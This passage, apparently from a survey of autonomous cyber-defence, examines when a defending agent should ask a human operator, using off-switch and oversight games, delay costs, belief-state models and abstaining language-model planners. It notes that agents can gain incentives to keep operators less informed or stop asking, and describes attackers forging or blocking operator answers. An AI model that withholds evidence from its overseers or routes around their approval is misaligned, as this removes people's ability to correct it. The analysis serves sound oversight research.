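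The assistant could fix this by telling the human which type of code it has. The human would then decide correctly every time, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait for the human's decision. The paper proves more generally that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human. This suggests that a cyber-defence agent should send the operator its evidence along with the question. An operator who receives only "isolate host?" may refuse isolations that the full alerts would have justified, and an agent that expects such refusals has a reason not to ask.

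A tired operator cannot absorb everything the agent could report, and a partial report can have unexpected effects. In some game-theoretic models, an agent that always waits for a human decision almost never waits after one message is added to the set it can send.

Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a second version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

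| Payoff from running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

A human who can read only the first digit of the version approves the code on 2.0 and refuses it otherwise. The pair's best expected payoff is then 1, which they get when the assistant always waits for approval. If the human can read the whole version number and the assistant still always waits, the human approves on 1.1 and 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to 7/6. The pair can get 8/6 if the assistant asks this better-informed human less often, running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. Since any question now concerns type B, the human can safely refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1.

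The expected payoff rises in this example, and the paper proves that extra information never lowers it when both sides follow the best joint plan. Measured by that payoff, less deference does no harm. But the payoff may leave out something people care about, and that is when a utility would most want its operator to see the decision.

People may not follow the best joint plan either. The paper also considers a human who ignores what the agent's decision to ask reveals, which it regards as more realistic. Extra information can then lower the payoff, so the agent could have a reason to keep the human less informed. This is a concern when a defender writes its own messages to the operator. All these results prove only that such games exist, and the paper leaves open how often they arise in practice.

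### A cost for delay

These results also assume that waiting for the human's answer does no harm. The server example can include a delay penalty k, subtracted from the payoff whenever the defender asks. This extension is not in the paper by Dable-Heath and colleagues, but it follows from their expected payoffs. Asking is then worth 5.2p − 1.8 − k. At p = 0.9 this is 2.88 − k, so asking beats isolating at once if k is below 1.88. If each minute of waiting adds 0.2 to k, the operator has 9.4 minutes to answer.

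| Operator reliability p | Gain from a free answer | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.6 minutes |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 4.2 minutes |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 6.8 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 9.4 minutes |
| 1.0 | 2.40 | 12 minutes |

In general, with G and L as before (the expected benefit of good isolations and the expected harm of bad ones), the defender asks when

p > (max(G, L) + k) / (G + L).

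If k is larger than the smaller of G and L, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and no operator is good enough. In the example this happens after twelve minutes, when even a perfect answer comes too late to be worth having.

A single figure for the harm per minute of waiting leaves out some of the difficulty. Waiting does harm mostly when an attacker is on the server, so an average harm of 0.2 per minute with a 70% chance of an attacker means about 0.29 per minute when one is there. A defender that is 90% sure of an attack (p = 0.9) should wait only 1.4 minutes, because each minute does more harm on average and it has less to learn from the operator's answer. The harm per minute is also unlikely to be steady, since the attacker may do more harm in the minute it reaches the pumps than in all the earlier minutes together.

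The defender must also allow for getting no reply. On half of all nights at this utility, nobody answers within ten minutes. Suppose that on the other nights a reply with p = 0.9 arrives after two minutes. Isolating the server at once has an expected value of 1.0. If the defender asks first and waits up to ten minutes for a reply before isolating the server, the expected value is 0.74. If it waits only two minutes, the expected value is 1.54, so asking this operator is worthwhile with the two-minute deadline but not with the ten-minute one.

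### The passenger who grabs the wheel

Kott argues against real-time intervention by comparing a cyber-defence agent to a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, the passenger can seize the wheel or let the car avoid the pedestrian itself. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert and less capable than the system, so it is best to leave the wheel alone. Kott thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber-defence. Engineers designed cars for human drivers, but hardly anything in a computer network suits human senses, and its events are too many and too brief for a person to follow.

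The argument is persuasive for the cases it describes. An operator watching a defender block and unblock connections many times a second has little chance of improving on any single decision. The remark about lost practice applies beyond cars, since an operator whom the defender rarely consults will get worse at answering. An estimate of p based on last year's record may therefore be too high.

Kott's argument compares the operator to a passenger who interferes uninvited and competes with the car at driving. The argument is much weaker when the defender has chosen to ask the operator. The operator at the water utility contributes a fact that the defender lacks, like a passenger who knows that the bridge ahead has closed. Reaction speed matters little in that case, provided the passenger speaks before the car reaches the bridge. Kott supports his conclusion with the analogy rather than with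 measurements of people overseeing defenders, so the conclusion is best read as a warning about fast decisions.

Many actions in cyber-defence are quick to take but slow or impossible to undo. Isolating the control server takes an instant, but the pumps may then be off for hours, and wiping the server may destroy data for good. When an action is slow to undo, a few minutes spent getting advice can be a short delay by comparison. How much the operator's delay matters depends on how quickly damage accumulates, as the table of waiting times shows.

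The defender can also slow the damage while it waits. At the water utility, it could block the suspicious outside address and keep the server connected to the pumps. If this cuts the harm from waiting from 0.2 to 0.05 per minute, an operator with p = 0.9 has almost 38 minutes to answer instead of 9.4. This helps only if the temporary measure works, and the block would barely hinder an attacker with a second route into the server. The measure must also be harmless, which the defender has to judge without help.

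When even a temporary measure must be taken within milliseconds, people can only decide beforehand. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures, while the procedures for authorising this take minutes or longer. They call this mismatch a "governance latency gap". In their view, people then exercise authority through the system's design, which sets what the agent may do alone and when it must involve a person. They add that most deployed systems are still tightly constrained.

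In their grid scenario, the defender may isolate parts of the network, reroute traffic and block outside addresses on its own, but it needs human authorisation to operate physical switches or change the logic of the relays that protect the grid. The scenario is a thought experiment without measurements, and its distinction between network and physical actions would do little to protect the water utility. Isolating the control server is a network action, so the defender could do it without authorisation, and the pumps would stop just as if it had operated a physical switch.

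### How well analysts perform

Choosing between these arrangements requires some idea of how reliable and quick people are. The closest evidence comes from *security operations centres*, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. Their analysts are specialists, so they probably do better than a plant operator who deals with an intrusion once in a career.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes alert fatigue to too many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure, which together make analysts less attentive and less consistent. An analyst's p may therefore be lower at the end of a shift than at the beginning. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language models for sorting alerts, cites the breach at the American retailer Target, where the security tools raised alerts but staff were overwhelmed by irrelevant ones. It also cites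 a 2025 IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. That figure is almost no use for estimating k, because it includes all the time before anybody noticed the intruder.

Software designers have given little thought to the analyst's time. *After the Breach* (2024) examined eleven systems that automate the analysis of attacks. Five ranked their alerts by priority, but only one accounted for the analyst's time, and only one considered whether the analyst could interpret the result. The paper also reports a test by Dong and colleagues, who rebuilt three earlier systems and found that only one, Unicorn, raised few enough alerts per machine per day to be practical. But Unicorn flagged the machine's entire graph of recorded events as malicious, which leaves the analyst to find the attack in it.

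The clearest figures on human review come from a model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), which calculates what happens as analysts check a larger share of alerts before anyone acts on them. The model starts with a detector that catches 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 14.3% of harmless cases.

| Share of alerts the analysts can review | Attacks that lead to action | Harmless cases that lead to action |
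|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review removes nearly all the false alarms but also loses about a tenth of the attacks, because the model's analyst recognises 90% of real attacks, and 90% of 98.4% is 88.6%. The false-alarm figures fit an analyst who wrongly confirms about one false alarm in twenty. These accuracies appear to be assumptions, so the table shows how a 90% accurate analyst would change a detector's results, not how accurate real analysts are.

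With the same accuracies, a review helps when the defender is in doubt but not when it is almost certain. In the server example, with a 70% chance of an attacker, asking this analyst is worth 3.0 before counting the harm from any delay, compared with 1.0 for isolating at once. If the defender is already 99% sure of an attack, asking is worth about 3.6 and isolating 3.9. Reviewing every alert misses some attacks because the analyst sometimes dismisses correct alerts. A defender that asked only in doubtful cases would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of that loss.

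Measuring p also requires agreement about what the right answer is. *REFINE* (2026) cites 2019 interviews by Kokulu and colleagues that found disagreements between managers and analysts at security operations centres, which could undermine the centres' work if left unresolved. If an analyst leaves a server running and the manager would have isolated it, the analyst's recorded reliability depends on whose judgement counts as correct. A defender trained on one set of judgements may rate a sensible operator as unreliable.

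Over-reliance on automation is another danger, because an operator who trusts the defender too much adds no information. *REFINE* also cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, in which analysts used language models mainly to help them understand alerts and seldom to make the decision. That is mildly reassuring, but an explanation can also influence a decision. In the server example, if an operator with p = 0.9 looks properly at half the questions and approves isolation in the rest without looking, the gain from asking halves to 0.94, and the longest worthwhile wait falls from 9.4 minutes to 4.7.

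A utility can measure its own operators' performance instead of relying on these numbers. It could send them staged questions with known answers, some at night, and record how long each reply took and whether it was right. It should keep separate scores for attacks and harmless events.

### Learning which decisions to hand over

If people are slow and tire easily, the agent should save its questions for the cases where an answer helps most. In machine learning, *learning to defer* means training a program to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. A good deferral rule accounts for the likely mistakes of both the program and the person, so the program keeps a case it finds hard if the person would do even worse.

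The nearest examples are in alert sorting, where programs that filter alerts already determine which ones a person sees. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) surveys 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 on software that filters, ranks and links alerts, or adds context to them, for analysts.

One such system, AACT, learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. Another, ALERTPRO, uses reinforcement learning to rank alerts, including those from multi-step attacks. According to *CORTEX*, reported results for such systems show useful reductions in workload with few missed attacks. But if analysts habitually close alerts that seem to come from a contractor's tool, a program trained on their decisions will also close the alerts caused by an attacker who uses that tool.

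Both systems decide which alerts need a person's attention, which is an easier problem than deciding who should isolate a server. An analyst can reopen an alert that a program wrongly closed, but changing a label cannot reverse a physical effect such as empty tanks. The results are therefore encouraging for reducing the number of questions, but they provide little evidence about the disruption that a defender with the same deferral rule would cause.

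### Games with a price for asking

Two game-theoretic models include a penalty for asking the human directly. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human first sends the agent a message about their preferences, and the penalty for communication grows with message length. Leaving the decision to the human requires one more unit of communication. If there is any penalty, an agent that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a rational human. An uncertain agent defers only if the expected improvement in the decision is at least as large as the extra penalty, which is the same comparison as the one with k.

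The paper concludes that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages to the agent. This is sound advice when designers choose the penalty, such as a deduction for contacting the operator. But designers don't control how fast an attacker moves. If they set the penalty for delay to zero in the defender's payoffs, the defender will wait while the attacker works towards the pumps. Designers can do more by making answers faster or by containing the attack in the meantime.

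*The Oversight Game* addresses when an agent should ask a human over a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust it or pay attention. The human can correct an action only if the agent asks and the human is paying attention. Both receive the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for paying attention.

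The paper's main guarantee is that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the human does not lose at any step where the agent gains by acting instead of asking. This is true almost by definition when the two share a reward. A weaker version applies when their interests differ but their total expected rewards never differ by more than δ. In that case, the human also gains at any step where the agent gains more than 2δ by acting alone. The paper also proves that if unsafe actions can be avoided entirely, some pair of strategies avoids them with the least oversight, and neither the agent nor the human can safely reduce that oversight alone.

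In the first experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 10 by 12 squares along a route it learned before the experimenters placed lava across it in three places. The human can only replace the agent's step with a random safe one. The penalty is 50 for an unsafe step, 0.1 when the agent asks the human, and 0.1 when the human attends. On a single step, asking and attending are therefore worthwhile together if they have more than a 0.4% chance of preventing an unsafe action. During training, unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates at which the agent asked and the human attended each fell from about half of all steps to 28%.

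The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant follows vague instructions to operate tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. The experimenters kept 30 scenarios for testing. Two language models of about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and human. Over ten training runs, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, while the model in the human's role was attentive in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

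This is a good demonstration that a small penalty can make an agent ask selectively, but it is poor evidence about human operators, because a language model played the human, so the overseer was never tired or absent. The scenarios also guarantee a safe outcome whenever the agent asks and the overseer pays attention, so p is effectively 1. Finally, the designers had to specify which actions are unsafe in which situations. At the water utility, isolating the server is a mistake only if no attacker is there, and nobody can specify that in advance.

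Operators should also worry about mutual neglect, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game even in dangerous situations. The agent wastes effort if it asks a human who never pays attention, and the human wastes effort watching an agent that never asks, so neither can improve matters alone. The paper guarantees convergence to an equilibrium, but not necessarily to the safe one, although its training runs did find safe behaviour. A utility could drift into the unsafe equilibrium over a few quiet months, as the night staff stop watching for questions and the agent learns that nobody replies.

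### Deceived operators and forged answers

An attacker who knows about the operator can also cause mistakes deliberately. One way is to deceive the operator, for example by altering the logs on the control server or showing normal tank levels while tampering with the pumps. An operator who is right 90% of the time on ordinary nights might then do much worse during a real intrusion.

Suppose this operator still recognises harmless events 90% of the time, but recognises an attack only half the time because of the deception. Asking is then worth 1.76 before any delay. That is still better than isolating at once, but the longest worthwhile wait drops from 9.4 minutes to 3.8. If the operator recognises fewer than about 23% of attacks, the defender should not ask. A record of correct answers from quiet periods would not measure how well the operator recognises attacks under deception.

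The attacker can also forge the operator's answer. Kott expects capable malware to cut or imitate a system's link to its remote monitoring centre as one of its first actions. If the real operator has p = 0.9 and a fraction f of the answers are forgeries that always order the worse action, the effective reliability is 0.9(1 − f). In the server example, asking stops being worthwhile once about 40% of the answers are forged. As with a stolen account, the defender can allow for forgeries only if it knows about them.

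A network has to authenticate commands by checking that each came from an authorised person and that nobody altered it on the way. A digital signature can do this as long as the signing key stays secret, but it should cover the question, the machine and the time as well as the answer "yes". Without those details, an attacker could record a genuine approval for isolating an idle laptop and replay it when the agent requests approval to isolate the control server.

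Authentication cannot protect an operator against false readings, because the operator may still sign the wrong answer with a valid key. The operator also needs evidence that the attacker cannot alter, such as a pressure reading that somebody takes at the pump or a phone call to the gate. Collecting this evidence takes time, so a more reliable answer usually has a larger k.

Signing the operator's replies does not ensure that they arrive. An attacker can block them, or set off enough false alarms to bury the real question, until the agent stops waiting and takes its default action. If that action is to isolate the server, an attacker who wants to stop the pumps only needs to trigger an alert and keep the operator from answering.

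## How a defender can estimate its own uncertainty

A defender consults its operator only when its own calculation is uncertain. In the game by Dable-Heath and colleagues, the designers give the defender its beliefs, but on a real network it has to infer them from alerts and can be unsure about quite different things.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

| Uncertainty about | Question at the control server | What can reduce it |
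|---|---|---|
| The state of the network | Is an attacker on the server? | Malware analysis, better sensors, or an operator who can phone the gate |
| The value of outcomes | How bad is an hour without the pumps tonight? | Somebody who knows the plant and its customers |
| Resemblance to training | Has the defender met anything like this before? | More training or a better model |

A defender can be certain about the attacker and still not know how much harm an outage would do. Suppose malware analysis has proved that an attacker is on the server. With the payoffs used so far, isolating the server is worth 4 and leaving it running is worth 0. But if there is a 40% chance that the tanks are nearly empty, in which case isolation is worth −5, isolating is worth only 0.4 on average. A perfect operator who knows the tank levels would raise this to 2.4 by leaving the server running when the tanks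 are nearly empty.

A defender can also be sure on both counts and still be wrong. Suppose a maintenance firm brings in a new tool that scans the network, but only attackers did so in the defender's training. The defender may put the probability of an attack at 99%, and would then ask only an operator who is right more than 98% of the time. Asking would not make the defender's estimates reliable. The operator could take over the decision, but the defender has no reason to hand it over if it relies on those estimates.

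### From alerts to a belief

The usual way to handle doubt about the network is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model in which a hidden state changes with known probabilities and produces observations that only partly reveal it. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a POMDP to a group of servers, called replicas, that together provide a service. Each replica is either safe or compromised, and the defender sees only alerts.

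At every step, the defender first predicts how the state may have changed since the last one. It then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule. If m is the predicted probability that a replica is compromised, the new belief after z alerts is

b = m × P(z | compromised) / [m × P(z | compromised) + (1 − m) × P(z | safe)].

In the paper's numerical example, a safe replica with no compromised neighbours has a 20% chance of becoming compromised at each step, and it then stays compromised until the defender recovers it. A replica raises between 0 and 7 alerts per step. The alert distributions in the paper imply these probabilities:

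| Alerts in one step | If the replica is safe | If it is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 21.5% |

Suppose the control server behaves like one of these replicas and is known to be clean. One step later, the predicted probability of compromise is 0.20. If five alerts arrive, the belief becomes

0.2 × 0.128 / (0.2 × 0.128 + 0.8 × 0.033) ≈ 0.49.

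With no alerts, the belief would have dropped to 0.05. After the five alerts, the prediction for the next step is 0.60, and four more alerts raise the belief to about 0.75. One simple rule in the paper recovers a replica whenever the belief exceeds 0.7, so it would recover this one now.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of intrusion. If the chance of compromise were 1% per step instead of 20%, the same five alerts would raise the defender's belief in a compromise only from 1% to about 4%.

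### Thresholds for acting and for asking

Threshold rules have a theoretical basis in *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of choosing when to take a step that one cannot repeat at will. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) applies it to a defender that can block a network's gateway. The defender earns a reward for blocking during an intrusion and takes a loss for blocking before one has started. Under these conditions, the best policy is a threshold rule.

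*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) extends the result to a defender with several such actions. It proves that the threshold never falls as the defender uses up its actions, so the last action requires at least as much evidence as any earlier one. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), assigns a particular defensive measure to each action in the sequence. A water utility might use the same order, blocking the suspicious outside address first and isolating the server last.

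In these models, the defender chooses only between acting and waiting. Adding an operator gives it a third option, asking, for beliefs between two thresholds. With the server's payoffs and an operator who is right 90% of the time, the adversary game's condition for asking is met when the defender's belief that the server is compromised is between 18% and 95%. Below that range the defender leaves the server running, and above it the defender isolates the server at once. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 0.4 points, the range shrinks to between 27% and 89%. A belief-state defender already computes the probability this rule uses.

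### Results from test beds

Exact belief updates become impractical on larger networks because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Hammar, Li and colleagues use a *particle filter*, which keeps a sample of possible network states and gives more weight to those that fit the alerts. The share of sampled states in which a machine is compromised serves as the defender's belief that it is compromised. The defender also simulates the next few steps before it acts, a technique called *rollout*.

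The researchers tested this on eight replicas on physical servers, using real attack programs and 30-second steps. They recorded 24,386 steps to learn what alerts look like. The score added penalties for unrepaired intrusions and needless recoveries, so lower is better. The belief-based defender scored 20.12, about the same as a defender trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which scored 19.71. Recovering replicas on a fixed schedule scored 168.09. PPO's results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.32, compared with 0.45 for the belief-based defender.

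The larger difference appeared when background programs changed the normal pattern of alerts. The belief-based defender adapted in 19 seconds and scored 20.92, while PPO needed more than half an hour of retraining and scored 49.71. But the belief-based defender starts adapting only after somebody updates the model of the network. Until then, it would keep computing precise probabilities from outdated alert patterns. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong model can degrade the policy.

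In CAGE 2, the method had a penalty of about 13.2, level with the best earlier defenders. Giving PPO the particle filter's output instead of only the latest observation cut its penalty from 280 to 119. But PPO seems to have been poorly trained here, since Martinez and colleagues report a penalty of only 21.5 for it against the same attacker, so the improvement is weaker evidence for tracking beliefs than its size suggests. The filter hardly helped Cardiff, one of the strongest CAGE 2 defenders, whose penalty fell from 13.69 to 13.31.

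*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) combines beliefs with language models. The system keeps a belief about each server, and a planner uses these beliefs to decide which server to recover first. A small language model writes the commands, which are tested on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the network, before anyone runs them. Compared with much larger language models, the system reduced the time spent on recovery actions by 15.1% on average and raised the recovery rate by 33.6%, in tests on five servers and three attack scenarios.

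To keep the belief manageable, Gao and colleagues assume that each server's state is independent of the others, even though their attack model lets an intrusion spread. Suppose one stolen password opens both the control server and its backup, and each has a 50% chance of being compromised. A belief that treats them as independent puts the chance that both are compromised at 25%, but the true figure is 50%. An operator asked whether to switch to the backup would get a misleading estimate. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) makes a similar assumption about recovery progress, and its system plans the response around the attack sequence it has inferred.

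### Doubt lost before the decision

A defender may compute a good belief about the system's state and then discard most of it. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) computes its belief with a particle filter. Passing the full belief to the neural network that picks the action would take about 10³⁹ inputs, so the network instead receives one state drawn at random from the filter. If the belief that an attacker is present is 0.7, 70% of draws contain an attacker and the rest contain none. Neither kind of draw shows the uncertainty, so the network cannot learn to ask a human when the belief is near 0.5.

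Hammar, Li and colleagues' method discards some of the defender's uncertainty in a different way. The policy they compute in advance rounds each belief to the nearest one in a fixed set. In CAGE 2, each belief in that set assigns all its probability to one simplified state. The simulations that follow use the unrounded belief, which may partly explain why they improved the test-bed score from 106 to 20.12. The filter also has only 50 particles, so a possibility with a probability of 1% is missing from the sample about 60% of the time. The defender then treats it as impossible, even though a small chance of serious harm is often the reason to ask a human.

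### A planner that abstains

Language models don't produce a belief of this kind, but designers can check whether a model's answers agree with each other. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) has the model predict the recovery time for each of its proposals. It argues that having an operator check every action would defeat the purpose of using a model. As a compromise, the planner in Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) seeks outside advice only when its proposals are inconsistent.

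The model proposes three actions and predicts how many further actions each would leave until recovery. The consistency score is

λ = exp(−0.9 × V),

where V is the variance of the three predictions. The planner abstains if λ is 0.9 or lower. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give a score of 0.82, so a disagreement of a single action is enough. After abstaining, the planner gets feedback from a digital twin or a security expert and tries again.

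The threshold was set using 100 cases in which the model's preferred action was a *hallucination*, meaning that it would not bring recovery any closer. It should let through at most 5% of such actions. This guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the 100, and an attacker who uses new tactics can violate that condition. The guarantee also limits the share of bad proposals that are accepted, not the share of executed actions that are bad. If half of 100 proposals are bad, and the planner accepts 5% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, a fifth of the actions it takes will be bad.

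On 25 incidents from four public datasets, the planner took 12.02 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for the next best model. Without abstention, its hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6%. It requested feedback 2.24 times on average, of which 1.13 were unnecessary. An operator would probably tolerate that rate during a rare incident, but not for every alert.

The score compares predicted recovery times, not actions. If the model proposes both isolating the control server and leaving it running, and predicts that recovery will take five more actions either way, the planner is scored as fully consistent and does not request outside input. The score also cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats in all three proposals.

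### Detecting unfamiliar situations

*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether the current situation resembles the training data. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added this check to a CAGE 2 defender in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*. The defender is "neurosymbolic" because it combines learned policies with a behaviour tree, a readable diagram of rules for choosing which policy is in control.

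The defender ran for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two standard attackers. *B_line* heads straight for the operational server, and *Meander* takes over each subnet before moving on. These runs produced a record of which network state followed each combination of state and action. During operation, a monitor looks up the latest transition in this record and raises an alarm if the transition's probability is at or below a threshold.

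The threshold proved very sensitive. The table shows how many of 1,000 new episodes contained at least one alarm when the attacker was the same as in training:

| Threshold | Meander | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

They therefore set the threshold to zero, so the alarm sounds only for transitions that never occurred in training. When the attacker switched from Meander to B_line during an episode, the monitor typically raised an alarm one step later. The paper gives no overall detection rate. With the full system running, each episode had zero to two alarms, so the monitor apparently missed the switch in some episodes, unless the switch came too late to matter. Alarms were much more frequent when the defender had no policy for the new attacker.

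Samaddar and colleagues write in their introduction that a trustworthy agent should pass unfamiliar situations to human experts. In the system they tested, the alarm triggers an automatic Restore of the affected machine without alerting a human, and the defender then switches to another policy if it has one. This works well in the simulator, where the network kept entering states new to the defender when the Restore was left out. At the water utility, however, the defender could wipe the control server because it had never encountered the maintenance firm's new tool.

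The defender could instead respond to the alarm by considering whether to ask an operator. One untested option is to average the defender's belief with 50% whenever the alarm sounds. A belief of 99% would become 74.5%, and the defender would then ask any operator who is right more than about 59% of the time. The size of this correction is arbitrary, but the defender would take unfamiliarity into account when deciding whether to ask.

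### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A probability is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Miscalibration affects when the defender defers to an operator. Suppose the defender gives an attack a probability of 99%, but an attacker is present in only 80% of such cases. The defender isolates the server at once. At the true rate of 80%, this is worth 2.0, while asking an operator with p = 0.9 would be worth 3.12.

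*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measures this for language models that write code. It groups answers by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the differences. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%, the code was secure far less often than the stated confidence implied. Writing code is a different task from judging alerts, but the result is a reason to check a language model's stated confidence before using it as a belief.

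*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes alert detectors' confidence scores as usually miscalibrated and recommends correcting them against past outcomes. The correction needs many cases with known answers, but a utility may see only one real intrusion in a decade. A correction learned elsewhere may not transfer, because attacks may make up a different share of cases there. If a score of 80% is accurate where half of all cases are attacks, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 4% where one case in a hundred is an attack.

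Language-model agents that investigate alerts make a more specific error. They often close an alert when their searches return nothing, although an empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them caused by the attacker. The agents could search the network's logs before closing an alert or escalating it to an analyst. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When searches returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

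Having the agent review its own decisions made them less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a second agent challenges each decision and a third one judges. The system requires stricter evidence to close an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

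The failure of the five designs is more informative than the success of the new one, because a simple script could also have done well on this test. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a script that escalated every alert from those rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The study also measured decisions rather than stated probabilities. Still, an agent that treats an empty search as proof of safety would rarely judge that it needed to ask for help.

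### Beliefs about payoffs

Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that the defender has beliefs about both the attacker's position and the payoffs, but belief-state methods provide only the first. Hammar, Li and colleagues fix the penalties for intrusions and needless recoveries in advance. A trained policy has no explicit payoffs, and its action probabilities cannot replace a belief about them, because a 60% chance of choosing Restore is not a 60% belief that restoring is right. Martinez and colleagues use a language-model tutor that affects the defender only through a bonus of at most 0.01 on a step's reward during training. Any uncertainty in the tutor's advice about how much a machine matters is therefore lost when training ends.

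The belief-state method could in principle include payoffs if a designer added the tank level to the hidden state, so that each particle contained both an attacker position and a tank level. Asking the operator would then be an action that gives information about both. For a trained defender, the designer could instead train several policies on different reward values and have the defender ask the operator when the policies disagree. None of the systems described here uses either method, and both methods depend on somebody listing the plausible values. If every set of reward values omits the risk of dirty water entering the mains, all the policies may agree on a harmful isolation.

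### An attacker who shapes the evidence

An attacker can make the defender wrongly confident that nothing is happening. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) adds a stealthy exploit to CAGE 2 that routine monitoring detects only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. Suppose the defender believes there is a 30% chance that an attacker has just exploited the control server, and no alert arrives. Ignoring false alarms, a defender that assumes the ordinary exploit lowers its belief to 2% and leaves the server alone. With the correct detection rate of 10%, its belief would be 28%, high enough to ask an operator with p = 0.9 if the answer came quickly.

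Potteiger and colleagues also let the attacker launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic and can serve as a diversion. They trained attackers to use the new actions and retrained the defenders against these attackers. The retrained defenders did better against the new attackers and remained robust against the old ones. But retraining can prepare a defender only for techniques its designers thought to include.

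Forged alerts have the opposite effect. In the replica example, seven alerts raise the defender's belief that a clean server is compromised from 20% to 92%, and seven more at the next step raise it to 99.8%. At 92%, the defender would still ask an operator with p = 0.9, provided asking carried no penalty. At 99.8%, it isolates the server without asking, so an attacker can stop the pumps without getting into the server.

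The designer can make the defender trust alerts less by including forgery in the alert model. If there is a 10% chance that somebody is forging seven alerts, whether or not the server is compromised, the first seven alerts raise the defender's estimated probability of compromise only to 41%. The defender then asks the operator instead of isolating the server, but this lets the attacker generate questions at will by triggering alerts on one machine after another. A limit on the number of questions would protect the operator, but the attacker could use it up before the real intrusion.

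Attackers can abuse alarms for unfamiliar situations in the same way. If any new event triggers an automatic Restore, as in the system by Samaddar and colleagues, an attacker can take a server offline just by behaving strangely.

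## Several defenders on one network, and defenders that learn

Large networks often need more than one defender. CAGE 4 has five, which guard different parts of the network and share a single reward. Defenders that would each ask the operator when working alone may not ask when working together, because the value of one defender's action can depend on what the others do.

### Two defenders and one operator

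Besides the adversary game, Dable-Heath and colleagues analyse a game with two agents and one human. Each agent can take one of two actions or ask the human, who then picks an action for it. The agents share beliefs about which of two games they are playing and how often the human is right. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this game corrigible only if its sole Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask the human.

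In their first case, both games are *monotone*, meaning that each agent has one best action whatever the other does. They picture two industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources to process. The same payoffs also fit two defenders, A and B, that guard one server each after an attacker has taken over one of the servers. Each defender can restore its own server or leave it running, and both receive the same payoff, ranked from 1 to 4:

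| | Attacker on A's server | Attacker on B's server |
|---|---|---|
| Both restore | 3 | 3 |
| Only A restores | 4 | 1 |
| Only B restores | 1 | 4 |
| Neither restores | 2 | 2 |

If the attacker is equally likely to be on either server, both defenders do best to ask whenever the operator is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the defenders are 90% sure that the attacker is on A's server, the operator must be right about 95% of the time before both ask. Like a single defender, they ask more readily when they are less certain and when the operator is more reliable.

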